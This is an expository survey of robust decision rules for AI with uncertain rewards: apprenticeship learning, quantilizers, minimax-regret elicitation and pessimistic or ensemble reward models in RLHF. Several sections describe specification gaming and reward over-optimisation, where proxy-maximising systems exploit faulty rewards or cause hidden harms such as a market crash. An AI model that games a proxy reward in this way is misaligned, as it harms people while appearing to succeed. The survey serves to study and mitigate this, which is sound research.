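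Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), remove the upper limit. Their system chooses a mixture of policies $\psi$, an opponent chooses the weights, and the payoff is the system's advantage over the demonstrator:

$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\min_{w}\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\big].$$

The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, so the designer must know whether more of each feature is good or bad. A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, so the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature with the smallest gain. The system therefore tries to make that smallest gain as large as possible.

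Suppose a human editor runs the news app with a policy that scores 4 for entertainment and 2 for information. Policy B scores (7, 3), a gain of 3 and 1, and policy C scores (4, 4), a gain of 0 and 2. Choosing between B and C by coin toss gains 1.5 on each feature on average, so it beats the editor by 1.5 whatever the weights, and no mixture of A, B and C guarantees more. Abbeel and Ng's method would instead aim to match the editor's (4, 2).

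The number of possible policies is usually far too large for the designer to solve this game directly. Syed and Schapire's algorithm approximates the solution:

1. Average the demonstrator's feature totals over a number of recorded runs.
2. Give every feature equal weight.
3. Find the best policy for those weights, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. Compare the policy's feature totals with the demonstrator's, and reduce the weight on each feature by more where the policy compares well. The next policy then concentrates on features where earlier ones fell behind.
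5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for $T$ rounds, then pick one of the $T$ policies at random and follow it throughout.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result satisfies

$$V(\psi)\ \ge\ V(\pi_E)+v^*-\varepsilon .$$

If we ignore approximation errors, $T\ge 40.5\ln k/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2$ rounds and $m\ge 18\ln(2k/\delta)/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2$ recorded demonstrations are enough, where $k$ is now the number of features. With three features and a discount factor of 0.9, values lie between −10 and 10, and coming within 1 of the target with 95% confidence takes about 4,450 rounds and 8,600 demonstrations. These are cautious upper limits, and they grow slowly with the number of features. A thousand times as many features would require only about seven times as many rounds, whereas Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs rounds in proportion to $k\ln k$.

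Both guarantees depend heavily on the list of features. Neither protects a passenger's comfort, for instance, if nobody thought to include it. If the best weighted sum still misses the true reward by up to 0.1 per step, Syed and Schapire's bound on the shortfall grows by 2 at a discount factor of 0.9. Designers who are unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative, but then any gain on one is a loss on the other, so $v^*$ is zero and the system just imitates. The same symmetry led plain maximin to switch the system off, and the baseline is why the system imitates here instead.

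Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simple simulator of a three-lane highway.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
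| Syed and Schapire's method, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The method improved on both demonstrators, but it had more collisions after watching the fast driver than with no demonstrator. The true objective might depend only on speed, so the system had to drive as fast as the fast driver to guarantee that it did at least as well. Without a demonstrator, it did not have to match anyone's performance and slowed down enough to avoid every collision. A system can therefore keep some of a baseline's faults even when it improves on that baseline overall.

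### Sampling from trusted actions

Harms that are missing from the feature list require another approach. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. The announcement describes Jessica Taylor's proposal, published in 2016, to replace maximisers with quantilizers.

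A $q$-quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution $D$ of actions, such as how often people choose each action when doing the task. It ranks the actions by the proxy reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the total probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its probability under $D$. With $q=1$ it imitates people, and as $q$ approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

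The limit on hidden costs follows from how much the quantilizer can favour any one action. The actions it keeps have a combined probability of $q$, so it divides their probabilities by $q$ to make them sum to one. Every action's new probability $Q(a)$ is therefore at most $D(a)/q$. If the hidden cost $c(a)$ is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

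The designer needs only some confidence that people's usual behaviour has a low cost on average, even if she doesn't know which actions have hidden costs.

Suppose traders make 1,000 different trades equally often, with visible profits spread evenly from 0 to 100. One of the trades also causes a hidden loss of 5,000, so the hidden loss averages 5 per trade. In the worst case, the harmful trade is also the one with the highest visible profit.

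| $q$ | Average visible profit | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 10 | 65 |
| 0.32 | 84 | 16 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 500 | −400.5 |

A system that always made the most profitable trade could end up with −4,900. A fairly mild quantilizer, which keeps about a third of the trades, has the best guarantee. If the traders' average hidden loss were 50 or more, imitating them would have the best guarantee.

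Best-of-$n$ sampling, the method used in the over-optimisation experiments described earlier, has a similar limit. It can select a response only if one of the $n$ draws produces it, so it makes no response more than $n$ times as likely as it would be in a single draw. This limit is reassuring when $n=10$ but not when $n=60{,}000$.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains how quantilizers relate to maximin. The true reward is the proxy $U$ plus a hidden part $I$. An opponent chooses $I$, subject only to its average over people's behaviour being no lower than $-k$, where $k$ is now the limit on the average hidden loss. The designer can therefore forget things when writing the proxy, as long as people's behaviour takes account of them. Carey shows that the best strategy depends on what else the opponent can do.

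- If actions can be secretly much worse than the proxy indicates but not much better, some quantilizer has the best guarantee, as Taylor proved.
- If hidden losses can't exceed some limit $c$ but hidden gains are unlimited, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the proxy or imitating people. With $k=5$ and the visible profits above, maximising guarantees $100-c$ and imitation guarantees 45, so the designer should maximise if $c$ is below 55.
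- If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any departure makes some actions more common and others rarer. The opponent can put enormous losses on the former and balance them with enormous gains on the latter, so that people's average stays the same.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three altered video-game and control tasks in which maximising the proxy led to absurd behaviour, such as leaning forward and falling over instead of walking. Quantilizers beat maximisers on all three tasks but did not reliably beat imitation, although Carey reports in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines. Only the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ on the walking task did substantially better than imitation, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to a pinball game, and quantilizers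 did better on another task.

Acting repeatedly weakens the bound. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and one reason is that the limit on each action compounds. If a system with $q=0.1$ chooses each action separately, any particular sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely as it was among people. That matters if the harm requires a sequence, such as disabling an alarm and then opening a valve. The designer can restore the tenfold limit by sampling whole plans, but she then needs a trusted distribution over them, which is harder to learn from a few hundred demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to long tasks in which some states give false rewards, and finds a bound that is weak but still rules out the worst possible regret.

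### What a baseline costs

Requiring improvement under every set of weights rules out good trades between features. In the news app example, if readers care only about entertainment, the coin toss between B and C is worth 5.5 and A is worth 10, so the coin toss has a maximum regret of 4.5. The minimax-regret mixture of A and B has a maximum regret of only 2. But that mixture is worth (8, 2), which is no better than the editor's policy on information, so choosing it means giving up the guaranteed advantage of 1.5.

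Quantilizers can't choose anything that people never do, and they need a very small $q$ to find a rare good plan. If one human plan in a million would solve the problem, the bound on hidden harm for a system that selects it every time is a million times the human average. A quantilizer suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a typical person is enough, but not a search for a new drug that no chemist would have thought of.

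### Irreversible harm

Maximin is easiest to defend when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose an action gains 30 compared with holding back if $r_1$ is right and loses 1,000 if $r_2$ is right. A system using maximin holds back. So does one using minimax regret if it can't randomise, because a maximum regret of 30 is better than one of 1,000. If it can randomise, it acts with probability $30/1{,}030$, or about 3%, by the earlier formula for two options. A hospital that could give a new treatment to 3% of its patients might find this a sensible hedge. But if there is only one decision and nobody can undo it, randomising this way means a 3% chance of disaster if $r_2$ is right.

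If the possible loss were 10 instead of 1,000, minimax regret would favour acting even without randomising. Maximin would still rule out acting, and how reasonable that is depends on whether 10 fully measures the harm. If it does, giving up a possible gain of 30 is hard to justify without some reason to think $r_2$ likely. But a reward model may greatly understate the harm of a disaster unlike anything in its training data, and if the mistake is permanent, the designer will have no chance to correct the score.

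Maximin doesn't distinguish permanent harm from temporary harm. Even if the operator could reverse the action after losing 1, maximin would still require holding back and giving up the gain of 30. The rule is therefore more reasonable when holding back can be reversed and acting can't. If waiting one period would show which reward function is right and reduce the gain only from 30 to 27, the designer risks losing 3 by waiting and 1,000 by acting immediately. She also needs some reason to take the harmful reward function seriously, since the worst case can come from any function that nobody has ruled out.

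For worst-case planning to make sense, holding back must also be safe. A driverless car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway whenever it is unsure is taking one of the most dangerous actions available. In such cases, a careful driver's behaviour is a better baseline than inaction.

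## How is a minimax-regret policy found, and when should the system ask instead?

In the news app example, the designer could find the minimax-regret policy by writing out a table of regrets. This is rarely practical in sequential problems. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are $5^{10}$, or almost 10 million, policies that always take the same action in the same state, and the feasible set usually contains infinitely many reward functions. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) compute the policy without listing all the policies or reward functions, then use the result to decide what to ask the person whose preferences are unknown.

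### Policies as visit frequencies

In the engine example, adding 0.76 to every entry of reward function B makes A and B agree at low mileage. It doesn't change which plan is best under B, because the engine runs forever.

| Mileage | Action | A | B plus 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 1.06 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | 0.36 |

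Only the payoff $h$ from keeping a high-mileage engine for one period is now uncertain. Suppose the designer considers any value from 0.20 (A) to 1.06 (B) possible. According to the survey, the payoff from replacing a high-mileage engine is $h-0.7$, so she can calculate every entry once she knows $h$.

As in the proof about average rewards, let $d(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. An operator who starts with a high-mileage engine has two plans worth considering.

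| Plan | Low, keep | High, keep | High, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace at high mileage | 6.21 | 0 | 3.79 |
| Never replace | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A policy's value, written $r\cdot d$, is the sum of each of these frequencies times its reward. Under A, replacing is worth $6.21\times1.00-3.79\times0.50$, or 4.31, and never replacing is worth $10\times0.20=2$. For any $h$, the advantage of replacing is about $3.55-6.21h$, so replacing is better only when $h$ is below 0.57.

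Frequencies turn the choice of a policy into a choice of numbers that satisfy linear constraints. If $p_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, a set of non-negative numbers $d$ describes some policy exactly when, for every state $s'$,

$$\sum_a d(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

In words, the system can only be in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. Dividing each frequency by the total for its state gives the policy: $\pi(a\mid s)=d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$. The feasible set of reward functions is also defined by linear inequalities, such as $0.20\le h\le1.06$.

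In this notation, Regan and Boutilier split the minimax-regret rule into three stages:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Regret}(d,r)&=\max_{d'}\; r\cdot d'-r\cdot d,\\
\text{MaxRegret}(d)&=\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\text{Regret}(d,r),\\
\text{MinimaxRegret}&=\min_{d}\;\text{MaxRegret}(d).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $d'$ is a rival policy, the one that the designer would wish she had chosen if $r$ turned out to be right.

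### Adding one objection at a time

For a fixed reward function and a fixed rival, the requirement that regret stay below some number $z$ is a single linear inequality in $d$. Writing down every such inequality is hopeless, but only a few of them usually matter. The algorithm, known as constraint generation, finds those few:

1. Keep a list of pairs, each made up of a reward function $r_i$ and a rival $d'_i$.
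2. Solve the master program, a linear program that finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the pairs on the list: minimise $z$ subject to $r_i\cdot d'_i-r_i\cdot d\le z$ for every pair.
3. Solve the subproblem: search the whole feasible set for the reward function and rival that give this policy its largest regret.
4. If that regret is larger than $z$, add the pair to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

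In the engine example, suppose the algorithm starts with the best plan for A and an empty list.

| Round | Proposed policy | $z$ from the master program | Pair found by the subproblem | Actual maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace | 0 | B, never replace | 3.03 |
| 2 | Never replace | 0 | A, replace | 2.31 |
| 3 | 43% replace, 57% never replace | 1.31 | None worse | 1.31 |

The final policy is a mixture of the two plans. Converting the mixture's frequencies back into a policy gives one in which the operator replaces a high-mileage engine with a probability of about 22% each period. Choosing one of the two plans at random at the start, with the probabilities in the table, would have the same expected value.

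If someone stops the algorithm early, it still gives lower and upper bounds on the minimax regret. The master program includes only some of the objections, so its $z$ is never higher than the true minimax regret. The subproblem tests one policy against all of them, so the maximum regret it finds is never lower. After round 2, the designer knows that the minimax regret is between 0 and 2.31.

### Why planning one step at a time fails

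Ordinary planning algorithms use dynamic programming, which works out the best action in each state from the values of the states that might follow, regardless of how the system got there. Regret can't be worked out state by state like this when the same unknown reward function applies throughout.

A step-by-step calculation would overstate the regret because it would let the opponent change $h$ between periods. The opponent would set $h$ to 1.06 in a period when the operator replaces the engine and to 0.20 in a period when she keeps it, but no reward function in the feasible set does both. A high $h$ raises the regret of a policy that keeps high-mileage engines less often than its rival does, and a low $h$ does the same for a policy that keeps them more often. Which case applies depends on total visits over the whole future, which can't be determined from a single state. Dynamic programming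 does work if the uncertainty in different steps is independent, but a person's preferences usually stay the same from one step to the next.

Most of the difficulty is in the subproblem. Finding the worst reward function for a fixed rival is a linear program, and finding the best rival for a fixed reward function is ordinary planning. Searching for both at once is harder because it means maximising $r\cdot d'$, a product of two unknowns. Regan and Boutilier do this with a mixed-integer program, in which on-off variables record the rival's action in each state. In the worst case, the search has to cover an enormous number of combinations.

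Alternating between the two easy problems is faster but can miss the worst pair. Suppose a policy follows the replacement plan with probability 0.1 and otherwise never replaces. If the search starts at reward function B, the best rival is never to replace. Against that rival, the worst reward function is B again, so the search stops and returns a regret of 0.30, even though the policy's regret under A is 2.08.

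Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax-regret policy with uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every problem, and there probably isn't one. Ordinary planning and maximin over the same kind of reward set are easier because they can be solved with linear programs.

### Faster methods

Later methods use the fact that most policies are never the rival that produces the most regret. A policy is non-dominated if it is strictly better than every other policy under at least one feasible reward function. A rival that maximizes regret can always be found in this group. The engine example has four policies that each take a fixed action in each state, but only the two plans above are ever best for an operator who starts with a high-mileage engine.

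Xu and Mannor write the whole problem as one linear program, using a list of non-dominated policies. For each rival on the list, duality, a standard result about linear programs, lets them replace the search for the worst reward function with a few extra variables. Solving the program gives the weight for each non-dominated policy, and this is simple if the list is short. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, keep the master program described above but solve the subproblem with one small linear program for each non-dominated rival.

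Both methods first need the list of policies that are each best for some feasible reward function. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm, πWitness, starts the list with one such policy. It then looks for a feasible reward function under which changing one action in one state of a listed policy would beat every policy on the list. If it finds one, it adds the best policy for that reward function and searches again. Each search compares against the entire list, so the algorithm slows down as the list grows.

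Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, avoid these comparisons by dividing the feasible set into regions. Each non-dominated policy is best in one region, and linear inequalities define that region's borders. In the engine example, the feasible set runs from 0.20 to 1.06, with one border at 0.57. The algorithm starts in any region, works out its borders, steps just across each one and solves an ordinary planning problem there. It repeats this until it finds no new regions. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of non-dominated policies.

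They also tested a faster version, which follows random straight lines across the map and collects only the policies found along them. The table gives the average time to get within 5% of the true minimax regret, measured on a few random problems of each size, all with five actions.

| States | Unknown numbers in the reward | Non-dominated policies | Oh and Kim's method | πWitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
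| 16 | 2 | 30.5 | 0.3 s | 2.5 s |
| 32 | 3 | 716.4 | 3.3 s | 108.9 s |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252.2 | 22.0 s | 356.8 s |
| 64 | 4 | 10,696.8 | 26.1 s | 243.1 s |

On the largest problems, πWitness got within 5% after finding only about 72 policies, while Oh and Kim's newer method collected about 730. The newer method was faster because it took so little time to find each policy, not because it chose them better. The results fit Regan and Boutilier's conclusion that a small part of the list can give a close approximation.

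The number of unknowns in the reward function matters more than the number of states. A reward function for 64 states and 5 actions could contain 320 numbers, but these problems had at most four unknowns. Adding one unknown to the 64-state problems increased the number of non-dominated policies more than eightfold. These methods are practical when a designer can describe the reward with a few weights, but much less practical when every entry is uncertain.

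Regan and Boutilier reduce the burden in two ways. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* uses rewards that are sums of separate parts. If ten yes-or-no features describe a state, there are 1,024 possible states, but a reward that adds up one contribution per feature has only ten weights. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* adds and removes policies while the system is asking questions. Each answer shrinks the feasible set, so policies that were best only in the discarded part no longer matter.

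### Choosing a question

Regan and Boutilier's system asks bound queries, such as "Is keeping a high-mileage engine for one period worth at least 0.63?" Either answer adds a linear inequality to the feasible set, so the same algorithm can compute the new minimax-regret policy. The system stops asking when the remaining regret is small enough.

They compare two ways of choosing a question. One takes the reward entry with the widest remaining range and asks about its midpoint. The other takes account of the current solution, by multiplying the width of each range by how often the proposed policy or its rival uses that entry:

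$$\text{score}(s,a)=\big[r_{\max}(s,a)-r_{\min}(s,a)\big]\times\max\{d(s,a),\,d'(s,a)\}.$$

The system then asks about the midpoint of the range with the highest score.

The two strategies can choose very different questions. Suppose the survey had not covered replacing low-mileage engines, so that the payoff could be anywhere from −8 to −0.5, a range of 7.5 compared with 0.86 for $h$. A system that always halves the widest range would ask four questions about replacing low-mileage engines before it asked about anything else. The answers would be useless because neither sensible plan replaces a low-mileage engine. The current-solution strategy gives that entry a score of zero and asks about high mileage immediately.

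Suppose the system asks the person whether $h$ is at least 0.63, the midpoint of its range in the original example. If she says yes, never replacing is best for every remaining value, so the system can stop asking without learning where $h$ lies between 0.63 and 1.06. If she says no, the minimax regret falls from 1.31 to 0.31. It doesn't fall to zero because the remaining range still includes values between 0.57 and 0.63.

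Regan and Boutilier tested the approach on a simulated user who had a known reward function and answered every question correctly. They compared policies computed with minimax regret and with maximin, pairing each rule with both ways of choosing questions. Minimax regret with current-solution questions did best. It found near-optimal policies while much of the reward function was still unspecified, and after the early questions its policies even had better guaranteed values than maximin's, although maximin optimises exactly that measure. A likely reason is that the minimax-regret calculation also produces a rival policy, and the differences between the two policies show which rewards could change the decision. A maximin solution includes no rival policy, so it gives less guidance about what to ask.

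### When answers are hard to give or wrong

Few people know whether something is worth 0.63. A question about a gamble can get the same information without mentioning that value: "For this period only, would you rather run a high-mileage engine, or take a 75% chance of running a low-mileage engine and a 25% chance of paying to replace one?" The gamble is worth $0.75\times1.00-0.25\times0.50$, or about 0.63, so someone who prefers the high-mileage engine has answered yes to the original question. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003) uses such questions, called standard gambles, and shows how to find the best next question efficiently under several measures of improvement.

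Mistaken answers are a more serious problem. If A is right but the person wrongly says yes to the question about 0.63, the system discards every value below 0.63, including the true one. It then calculates a maximum regret of zero for never replacing the engine and stops, although the operator will lose 2.31. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) criticises earlier minimax-regret methods because they cannot handle inaccurate or contradictory answers. A Bayesian system would treat the true value as less likely instead of impossible, and later answers could correct the mistake. A minimax-regret system can leave a margin around each answer, but then it learns less from correct answers.

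### Learning the weights instead of choosing a policy

Asking only what the current decision requires saves time, but the answers may be of little use for the next decision. Suppose the news app can follow a policy that scores 7 for entertainment and 3 for information or one that scores 2 for both. The (7, 3) policy is better whatever weights readers put on the two, so its maximum regret is zero and the system needn't ask. If developers later create a policy that scores (3, 9), the (7, 3) policy could have a regret of 6, and the system has no information about the weights.

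Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, face this problem with the US rules for allocating donor hearts. The outcomes an allocation policy can achieve depend on the supply of donors, the patients and medical practice, all of which change, so they try to learn each person's weights accurately enough to use with any set of policies.

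Regret can still measure success, but only if it covers every possible mix of outcomes. Let $w$ be the person's true weights and $\hat w$ the estimate, both scaled to length one. If the available outcomes are all the profiles $x$ of length one with no negative entries, the best profile for the person is $w$ itself, with a value of 1. Choosing $\hat w$ instead gives a regret of

$$1-\hat w\cdot w=\tfrac12\lVert \hat w-w\rVert^2.$$

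A small regret over this whole set therefore means the estimated weights are close to the true ones. To get within 0.05 of them, the system has to reduce the regret to 0.00125.

Participants compared pairs of overall results for the transplant system, described by six measures:

- life-years gained per donor heart
- survival on the waiting list
- the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year
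- transplant rates for socio-economically disadvantaged patients
- transplant rates for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance that hearts travel

The question is what people want the system to achieve, not which of two patients should receive a heart. Zilberstein and colleagues assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six measures. Without some structure like this, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of measures.

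The method has two phases. In the first, it starts with all possible weights and narrows them to those that fit the person's answers. For each question, it picks a central point in the remaining set and shows the person two results that would be equally good if those central weights were right, so either answer rules out a substantial part of the set. After up to 30 of these questions, it switches to a slower procedure with a proven limit on the expected number of questions. In this second phase, the person ranks a small sample of possible results, and the method eliminates others that cannot be best given that ranking.

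In simulations with 20 random sets of weights for each accuracy target, the combined method needed fewer questions than an adapted minimax-regret method. The comparison is not entirely fair to minimax regret because it tested how accurately each method recovered the weights. Minimax regret is designed to choose a good policy with few questions, so it would normally stop much earlier.

The 26 people who completed the study, recruited through academic communities, needed 39.8 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74. They then each answered ten additional random comparisons. The weights learned from their earlier answers predicted 75.8% of these new answers, or 80.0% without the ones marked "too close to call". The researchers excluded people who gave up, who had answered 8.3 questions on average.

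The guarantee assumes that people answer exactly according to fixed weights. If everyone did, the learned weights would misjudge the gap between two results by at most 0.1, so counting predictions within 0.1 as correct would give 100% accuracy. The actual figure was 91.2%. The remaining answers must reflect mistakes, changing preferences or a utility that isn't a weighted sum. For the 13 people who wrote explanations, the best language model, given both their answers and their explanations, predicted 79.2% of answers, compared with 82.3% for the learned weights.

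On average, participants put 37% of the weight on life-years gained and 28% on survival on the waiting list. Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to maximise participants' average utility, and tested it in a simulation of events from April to December 2019. The policy achieved 95% of the utility available to a planner who knew the future, compared with 66% for the current US rules. But a simple policy that always chose the patient with the largest predicted gain in life-years achieved 92%, so learning participants' exact weights through the forty questions accounts for at most a small part of the improvement over the current rules.

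### When to ask and when to act

The minimax regret gives a simple limit on how much effort to put into questions. Let $M$ be the minimax regret now, and let $M_i$ be the minimax regret after answer $i$. An answer only removes reward functions from the feasible set, so $M_i$ can't be larger than $M$. If a question costs $c$, in the same units as regret, it is worth asking when

$$c< M-\max_i M_i.$$

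The right-hand side is the reduction in regret that the question guarantees, whatever the answer. Questions can't reduce regret by more than $M$ in total, so if asking even one would lower utility by more than $M$, the system should act without asking.

In the engine example, $M$ is 1.31. Asking whether $h$ is at least 0.63 leaves a regret of either 0 or 0.31, so the question is worth asking if it costs less than 1.31 − 0.31 = 1.00. Asking whether $h$ is at least 0.57 would settle the plan whatever the answer, so that question is worth up to 1.31. Another keep-or-replace question from the survey is worth nothing, because its answer would be the same under every remaining reward function. If the answer will apply to 100 identical engines, the regret is 100 times as large but the cost of asking stays the same, so even an expensive question is worthwhile.

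A system that looks only one question ahead can stop asking too early. Suppose an action gains 10 if the answers to two yes-or-no questions match and loses 10 if they differ, while doing nothing is worth zero. Without any answers, the minimax-regret policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to act, which has a maximum expected regret of 5. One answer leaves the regret at 5, but both answers remove it. If asking each question lowers the total value by 2, the system should ask both, because they remove 5 of regret and lose only 4 in value. The system should therefore compare the regret that a whole sequence of questions removes with the value lost by asking them.

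The rule also judges a question by its least helpful answer. If a question would remove all the regret in nine cases out of ten and none in the tenth, its guaranteed reduction is zero. A designer with reliable probabilities $p_i$ for the answers could replace $\max_i M_i$ with the average, $\sum_i p_iM_i$. The robot in the off-switch game uses probabilities for the reward as well. In every version, the system has to ask before it takes any step it can't undo.

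### What developers tell language models to do

AI companies give their language models similar advice in ordinary words. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells its Claude models to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, it advises them to avoid losing time to waiting where they can, for example by making their choices easy to reverse. It also says that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models to weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the burden of taking up more of the user's time. When a task takes little effort or is easy to reverse, they can make reasonable assumptions and carry on.

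For everyday requests, this is close to point-optimisation, since the model acts on the most likely meaning. When more is at stake, it resembles a Bayesian version of the ask-or-act rule. Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear out some old files, and there is a 90% chance that she means only the temporary ones. If the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0.2 for asking a question, the expected loss from guessing is 0.1, so the assistant should go ahead. If a wrong guess would permanently delete her archive, a loss of 100, the expected loss from guessing is 10, so the assistant should ask.

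Minimax regret does not take the 90% into account. Even when a wrong guess carries a regret of only 1 either way, the lowest expected regret a system can guarantee without asking is 0.5, by tossing a coin between the two meanings, so a system using this rule would ask in both cases. A chatbot that followed it would question its users about every request with a second possible meaning, however unlikely. Both companies instead rely on the model to judge which meanings are plausible, and that judgement works like a prior. If the model is confidently wrong about what the user means, it will not ask.

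## Do robust rules improve language models trained on human feedback?

A language model can ask a user what she means, but its training still depends on a reward model that may be wrong. Researchers have tried to make training safer with versions of the rules described so far. Most are pessimistic, meaning they give less credit to responses whose quality is uncertain. In 2026 researchers also tried minimax regret, which did better than pessimism in a small experiment.

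### Pessimism about the reward

Suppose people have compared two new answers with a standard one. They compared answer A thousands of times, and its estimated advantage is 1.0, give or take 0.1. They compared answer B only a few times, and its estimated advantage is 1.4, give or take 1.0. Point-optimisation selects B because its estimate is higher. A pessimist compares the lower limits, 0.9 and 0.4, and selects A. This is maximin applied to a confidence set instead of the feasible set. The confidence set contains the reward functions statistically compatible with the comparisons. The pessimist measures values relative to a reference answer, here the standard one.

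In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023) prove that maximising the best-fitting reward can fail where the pessimistic rule learns at a nearly optimal rate. Intuitively, when many of the answers appear in few comparisons, at least one will probably get a high score by luck, and maximising the score will select it. The guarantee for the pessimistic rule holds only if the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

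This kind of pessimism accounts for sampling error but not identification error, so it doesn't resolve the engine example. If the developers' convention allows only B, the confidence set excludes A from the start.

### Ensembles of reward models

A large neural network has no simple confidence set, so developers often train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combine the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ in three ways:

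$$\bar R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\min}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=\bar R-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i).$$

Here is an example with five reward models, one of which greatly overrates an odd answer.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Odd | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The odd answer scores higher under the mean, but the plain one scores higher under the other two rules. As Coste and colleagues point out, the mean is not conservative, because a single faulty model can raise it. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one model does not overestimate the reward. But the minimum can err just as easily in the other direction, because one model that underrates an excellent answer is enough to reject it.

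All three formulas assume that a score of 2 means the same thing in every model, so developers have to choose a normalisation here too. For example, Wang and colleagues standardise each model's scores before combining them.

Ensembles also need extra memory and computation. To avoid this, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to a single trained reward model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) keeps the ensemble, but its members share one language-model encoder and each has its own linear layer. It uses the minimum of the members' scores.

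Sharing an encoder saves money but may make the members' errors more alike. *Scalable Ensembling* cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when their members are trained separately from the beginning. Even separately trained members usually learn from the same comparisons. Five reward models fitted to the engine survey under the same convention would agree almost perfectly, and their agreement would be no evidence about whether A or B is right.

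### One formula for several rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three ensemble rules from one principle. They give each response a probability distribution $p$ over possible rewards. An imaginary opponent can replace $p$ with a gloomier distribution $Q$, but pays a penalty for moving away from $p$:

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

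The opponent's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescales, which shifts weight towards low rewards. When $\beta$ is very large, the opponent can barely change the probabilities, so $\tilde r$ is close to the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. If the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $\tilde r$ equals $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

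For the odd answer above, the exact formula and the variance rule give these rewards.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/$2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 1.22 | −2.52 |

The odd answer still beats the plain answer's score of 2 at $\beta=10$, but loses at $\beta=5$. At $\beta=1$ the variance rule gives the odd answer −2.52, although no model scored it below 1. Hahami and colleagues point out that no belief about the ensemble's scores could justify that value. The variance rule fails here because the scores, four low and one very high, are far from normally distributed, and the rule penalises the answer for the size of the high score.

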